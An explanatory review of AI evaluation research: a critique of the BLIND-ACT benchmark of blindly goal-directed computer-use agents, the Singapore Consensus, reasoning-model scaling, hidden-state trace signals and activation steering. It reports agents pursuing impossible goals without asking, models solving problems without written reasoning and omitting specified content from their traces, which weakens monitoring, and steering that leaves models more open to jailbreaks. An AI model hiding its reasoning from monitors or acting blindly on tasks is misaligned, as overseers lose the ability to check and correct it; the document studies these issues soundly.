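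All three disagreements were false alarms, which were the likely kind of error because the judge was instructed to flag doubtful cases, with the note that "we do not want to miss any blind goal-directedness behavior". All three also involved contradictory or impossible goals. The published figures imply that the judge flagged ten of the 16 runs in that category, while people flagged seven. The judge was also instructed to flag an agent that recognized only near the end that a task was impossible. This rule is debatable, since trying something before giving up can be reasonable.

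If three in ten of those flags were wrong for every agent, the average rate on contradictory or impossible goals would fall from 87% to about 61%, and the overall average from 81% to about 72%. This rough estimate comes from 16 runs by one agent, but it suggests that the instruction raised the rates somewhat without accounting for most of them. The people who labelled the runs for the human check had also helped create the benchmark, so their agreement with the judge shows that it applied their definition correctly, but not that outsiders would accept that definition.

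The agents' standard instructions probably raised the rates too. Most agents were prompted not to give up easily and to try their best. The prompt for Computer-Use-Preview went further, saying "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." Asking is often the right response to an ambiguous request, so some of what the benchmark counts as blindness may have been agents following their instructions.

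The choice of tasks matters even more, because Shayegani and colleagues tested their tasks on several agents and dropped the tasks that did not reliably produce the behaviour. This is a sensible way to study a failure, much like Eureka's focus on hard benchmarks, but it means that 81% is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in everyday use.

All nine models are now out of date, and there appear to be no published BLIND-ACT results for their successors. The nearest equivalent is *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which tests newer agents, including Claude 4.5 Opus, on a separate benchmark of 300 tasks with harmless-looking instructions. Overall, it finds that such instructions still expose serious weaknesses. Because the tasks are different, its results cannot show whether agents have improved on BLIND-ACT.

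Shayegani and colleagues do not expect prompts to solve the problem. They suggest monitoring agents as they work, training on examples of the failure, and activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal numerical values while it runs.

### The Singapore Consensus

Many of these measurement difficulties also appear in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, among them researchers, company staff and government officials. The document sets technical research priorities in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release.

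Its section on assessment starts by observing that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world. It calls for better tests, including automated ones that change over time, and for keeping test materials secure so that developers cannot game them. It also calls for a science of measurement. A good test should measure a real ability rather than skill at taking tests, its results should carry over to actual use, and it should capture the abstract quality it claims to measure, such as deception. Whether BLIND-ACT's results carry over to actual use is open to question because of how its authors selected the tasks. Whether it captures the quality it claims to measure is also open to question, because some prompts discouraged agents from stopping.

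The document also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and calls for research on both. Eureka mostly measures capability, while BLIND-ACT measures a tendency. The document recommends that outside auditors have no direct access to a model's parameters, and that the developer not know exactly which tests the auditors run.

Balachandran took part in the conference, and the document names her and Besmira Nushi as individual contributors. This is weak evidence of her own views. An eight-member committee wrote the first draft, the participants commented on it, and the organizers revised it over several rounds to reflect points of broad agreement. The final text doesn't show who proposed, accepted or disliked a particular sentence. According to a note, contributors took part in their individual capacities, so they were not speaking for their employers, but this doesn't mean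 that each of them endorsed every line.

The document defines loss of control, the most disputed subject, as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. It reports that experts differ greatly on how likely this is in the next several years, and it does not take a single position that she could have endorsed. A new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, followed in August 2026.

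Balachandran appears to have made no public statement of her own about loss of control or other catastrophic risks from AI. The Singapore Conference on AI's biography of her describes her research on reliability but includes no opinion on these risks. Her 2023 talk at Georgetown is the closest thing to a personal statement on risk.

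## Measuring reasoning and steering models

Eureka compared conventional models. By early 2025, several companies also offered reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate steps before answering. This text, called the reasoning trace, can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Writing a longer trace is one form of inference-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers in order to improve the answer. Another is asking the model the same question several times.

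### Longer traces and repeated attempts

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured what models gain from both. They tested four conventional models, including GPT-4o, and five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The eight tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME and Omni-MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), calendar planning, mazes, spatial relations (SpatialMap) and two classic hard problems in computing. In 3SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and in the travelling salesman problem (TSP), it must find the shortest route through a set of cities.

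Each model attempted every question five times, although two models completed fewer runs on some tasks. The simplest way to combine these parallel attempts is to take the most common answer. Balachandran and colleagues also calculated a best-of-five score, which counts a question as solved if any of the five answers is right. This score assumes a perfect verifier, a procedure that always recognizes a correct answer. They also ran attempts in sequence, in which a model that answered wrongly received feedback and tried again. The same model wrote the feedback after being given the correct answer, which it did not reveal. Real users have neither a perfect verifier nor feedback based on the correct answer, so both sets of results are upper estimates.

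The reasoning models did better overall, sometimes by a wide margin. On 3SAT, o3-mini scored 96%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, scored 13%. But the gains shrank as problems got harder. On TSP, the reasoning models stopped writing longer traces at about the sixth level of difficulty, while their accuracy kept falling. Repeated attempts also helped less on hard problems. With up to 256 attempts and a perfect verifier, GPT-4o went from 42% to 95% on a set of easy TSP problems but barely improved on a hard set.

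Some of the models' apparent skill may also have come from familiarity with the questions. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 40% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 1% on the 2025 exam, which came out after the model. The reasoning models' scores also dropped, by 7 to 30%.

Using more tokens also did not reliably lead to better answers. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet their accuracy was within three percentage points. On GPQA, the reasoning models used the most tokens on chemistry, where they did much worse than in physics. A long trace can therefore be a sign that a model is failing to find a solution. Token use also varied when the same model answered the same question repeatedly, even if it was right every time, so developers cannot easily predict what a correct answer will cost.

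All nine models are now out of date. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of much newer ones. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per problem, so a current model may be able to solve many of its problems without the long traces that the 2025 models needed.

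### A gap that guessing can close

Balachandran and colleagues also asked how much of the reasoning models' advantage a conventional model could match if the best of its five answers were always chosen. They subtracted the lowest best-of-five score, GPT-4o's, from the highest average accuracy of any model and called the difference the conventional-to-reasoning gap. It was only 3.5% on GPQA and 5.5% on SpatialMap, and they concluded that a conventional model with a good verifier could come close to the best reasoning models on such tasks.

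The GPQA result does not support this conclusion. GPQA questions have four options, so five independent random guesses are all wrong 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the time. Random guessing would therefore get a best-of-five score of 76%. The best models averaged between 76 and 78%. A gap of 3.5 points puts GPT-4o's best-of-five score at about 74%, so random guessing comes closer to the best reasoning model than GPT-4o does.

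GPT-4o was not guessing at random. It tends to repeat its answers, including wrong ones, so its five attempts cover fewer options than five random guesses would. But its best-of-five score is not a reliable measure of how much it knows, because the score depends almost entirely on the verifier, and a perfect verifier for a multiple-choice question is an answer key.

SpatialMap is also multiple-choice, so the same doubt applies. The tasks on which Balachandran and colleagues report large gaps are 3SAT, TSP, AIME and Omni-MATH, none of which offers a short list of options, so some of the contrast between tasks may come from the answer format. A fairer measure would subtract the score expected from guessing, or use a verifier that someone could build. Such a verifier is easy to build for 3SAT, since a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but not for TSP, because, as Balachandran and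 colleagues point out, confirming that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it.

### Training models to reason, and to write less

Balachandran also co-wrote two papers on training reasoning models. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on traces that o3-mini generated for more than 1.4 million prompts. Phi-4's accuracy on AIME 2025 and Omni-MATH rose by more than 50 percentage points. They also warn that AIME scores are unstable, since a model's average over five runs can change by 5 to 10 points when the five runs are repeated. The three-point difference between DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore too small to show which was better.

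Abdin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a stronger version that also wrote more. In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) found that much of the extra text did not help. On 72% of the AIME 2025 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, its longer answers were more likely to be wrong. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, since hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

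Their remedy, Group Filtered Policy Optimization, changes which answers the model learns from. For each training problem, the model writes up to 24 answers instead of the usual eight, then learns only from the shortest, at most eight of them. Correct answers still earn higher rewards. This takes more computation during training but saves tokens every time someone uses the model.

It cut "length inflation", meaning only the text that reinforcement learning had added, by 46 to 71% depending on the benchmark, without losing accuracy. On AIME 2025, ordinary reinforcement learning had lengthened the average answer from 10,900 tokens to 14,800. Removing 46% of that increase leaves about 13,000 tokens, so the whole answer is only about 12% shorter. A variant that selects for reward per token removed 71% of the increase on the same exam.

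### Reading the hidden states

Length is a crude guide to whether a trace is going well. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas and colleagues looked for a better guide in the model's hidden states, the vectors of internal values that every layer computes for each token. They tested whether the path of these vectors during a trace predicts a correct answer.

They divide each trace into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states within each segment. For a single layer, this gives one point per segment, h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. The overall movement is u = hₙ − h₁, and each step is vᵢ = hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁. They calculate three signals from these vectors for every layer and average each signal across layers.

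Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a direct trace passes through (0,0), (3,0) and (3,4), while a wandering trace passes through (0,0), (−3,0) and (3,4). Both have the same overall movement, u = (3,4), with length ‖u‖ = 5.

| Signal | Formula for one layer | Direct trace | Wandering trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net change | ‖u‖ ÷ n | 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 | 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 |
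| Cumulative change | ‖v₂‖ + … + ‖vₙ‖ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 7.21 = 10.21 |
| Aligned change | average of cos(vᵢ, u) | (0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.70 | (−0.6 + 0.94) ÷ 2 = 0.17 |

The cosine in the last row is 1 when a step points in the same direction as the overall movement, 0 when it is at right angles, and −1 when it points in the opposite direction. The wandering trace starts by moving away from where it will end, so its cumulative change is higher and its aligned change is lower. Net change is the same for both traces because it depends only on the first and last segments.

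Vilas and colleagues tested the signals on three open models with about 14 billion parameters each, using GPQA, AIME 2025 and TSP. Correct answers tended to come from traces with high net and aligned change and low cumulative change. The researchers measured this pattern with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The averages were 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for aligned change. Measures of the model's confidence in its final answer did worse, ranging from 0.44 to 0.59.

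The difficulty of the problems may explain part of this. Models write longer traces on harder problems and get more of them wrong. Cumulative change tends to grow with each added segment, and net change tends to fall because its formula divides by the number of segments, so both partly reflect length. Vilas and colleagues found that picking the shortest of five answers was on average 1.4 points less accurate than a majority vote, which suggests that length is a poor way to choose between answers to the same problem. But their ROC-AUC comparison doesn't include length as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much the signals add beyond length.

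They also used the signals to save computation. The model answers a question repeatedly, and the system accepts the first answer whose signal passes a threshold. If none of five answers passes, it takes a majority vote. This used 48% fewer tokens on average than always voting on five answers, and up to 70% fewer. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6%, with results ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 14.1.

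The savings are more convincing than the gain in accuracy, most of which comes from AIME 2025, an exam with only 30 problems. Averaged over the models and signals in the published results, accuracy rose by about 5.6 points on AIME, 1.6 on TSP and 0.2 on GPQA. The AIME comparison also seems uneven. Vilas and colleagues used 30% of the problems to set the thresholds and tested on the other 21, where each problem is worth almost five points. But the majority voting scores, such as 70% and 80%, match whole numbers of problems out of 30, so they appear to cover the full exam.

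The method also requires access to the model's hidden states. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for a model with downloadable weights, but customers who use a closed model over the internet receive only text.

### When there is little trace to read

GPT-6 Astra's success without written working is part of a wider change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind those findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written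 steps as their basic ability to predict text improves.

This limits any measure computed over a trace. Net, cumulative and aligned change all compare one segment with another, so a trace that fits in a single segment has no movement to measure. Vilas and colleagues chose segments of 500 tokens because even the set with the shortest answers averaged 5,000 tokens per answer. Signals that compare a model's layers could still work on a short answer, but they were less reliable in the team's tests, with average ROC-AUCs of 0.58 and 0.67. Token counts also become harder to interpret, since a model that solves a problem without writing anything down looks extremely efficient.

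AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words. The method of Vilas and colleagues might still work on long traces with misleading text, because it uses signals from hidden states, which do not depend on what the text says. They give the unreliability of written reasoning as a motive for their approach, but their experiments did not include models that were hiding something.

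Training models to give shorter answers saves money by cutting filler, but if it also removes steps the model used, a person or program monitoring the trace has less to go on. Shrivastava and colleagues measured accuracy and length, which don't show whether the removed text was filler or steps the model used.

### Changing the hidden states

Vilas and colleagues only read the hidden states. If a signal is wrong, the system may choose a bad answer, but the model still wrote that answer unaided. Activation steering changes the hidden states, so it can produce text that the model would not otherwise have written.

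In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (2024), which appeared at ICLR 2025, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues used activation steering to make models follow instructions more closely. To build a vector for an instruction, they took a request, such as one for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi, and wrote a second version that added an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the state without the instruction from the state with it. Averaging this difference over many requests removed most of what was specific to each request and left a direction that represented the instruction.

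As the model writes, they add a multiple of this direction to the hidden state at one layer, for every token. For format instructions, they choose the multiple that moves the state to its average position along the direction for prompts with the instruction. If that average is 8 and the current state is at 3, they add 5.

They tested this on four small models: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. When the prompt did not mention the required format, the models used it by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt did include the instruction, the models complied 60 to 90% of the time without steering, and steering clearly helped two of the four. Steering therefore works better when it is added to a written instruction than when it replaces one.

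To control length, they built one vector for brevity and varied its strength. In one example, Phi-3's outline of a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23 as the strength rose from 0 to 40. The same vector helped the model keep to explicit limits of one to five sentences.

Excluding a word was harder. A vector built from instructions to avoid a word made the model more likely to use it, apparently because the vector mostly represented the word itself. Stolfo and colleagues solved this by subtracting a vector for including the word.

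They also combined vectors by adding them at different layers. Steering Phi-3 for two requirements at once improved both, whether they were format and length or lowercase text and an excluded word. Vectors from the version of Gemma 2 that Google had trained to follow instructions also worked on the base version, which lacks that training. On the smaller Gemma 2, they worked better than the base model's own vectors.

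To check whether steering made responses worse, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about the quality of each response. Steering lowered the scores slightly, about as much as putting the instruction in the prompt did. In a few cases, the steered models repeated themselves or wrote nonsense.

Later work suggests that such damage can be serious. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, argue that steering with fixed settings can emphasize an instruction so strongly that the model does the task itself badly. They gave a model arithmetic word problems with formatting rules. Without steering, it followed the format 79% of the time and solved 83% of the problems. With PASTA, an existing steering method, it followed the format 99% of the time but solved only 48% of the problems. With SpotLight, another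 existing method, it solved 38%.

PASTA and SpotLight change how much the model attends to the instruction rather than adding a vector, so these figures are only indirect evidence about the method in the 2024 paper. That method also adjusts its strength from token to token for format instructions. The brevity vector has a fixed strength, so it is more open to the criticism. Kang and Kim's own method checks how plausible each steered token is under the unsteered model, and weakens the steering if the token is too implausible. With it, the model followed the format 99% of the time and solved 87% of the problems.

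Other side effects do not show up in tests of quality. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. In the usual checks, the models kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests. But they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Stolfo and colleagues' quality scores would not have detected this kind of problem. The risk is probably small when the goal is valid JSON or a shorter answer, but larger when the goal is safety, as in Shayegani and colleagues' proposal for computer-use agents. Anyone steering an agent for safety would need to test it both on ordinary tasks and against people trying to mislead it.
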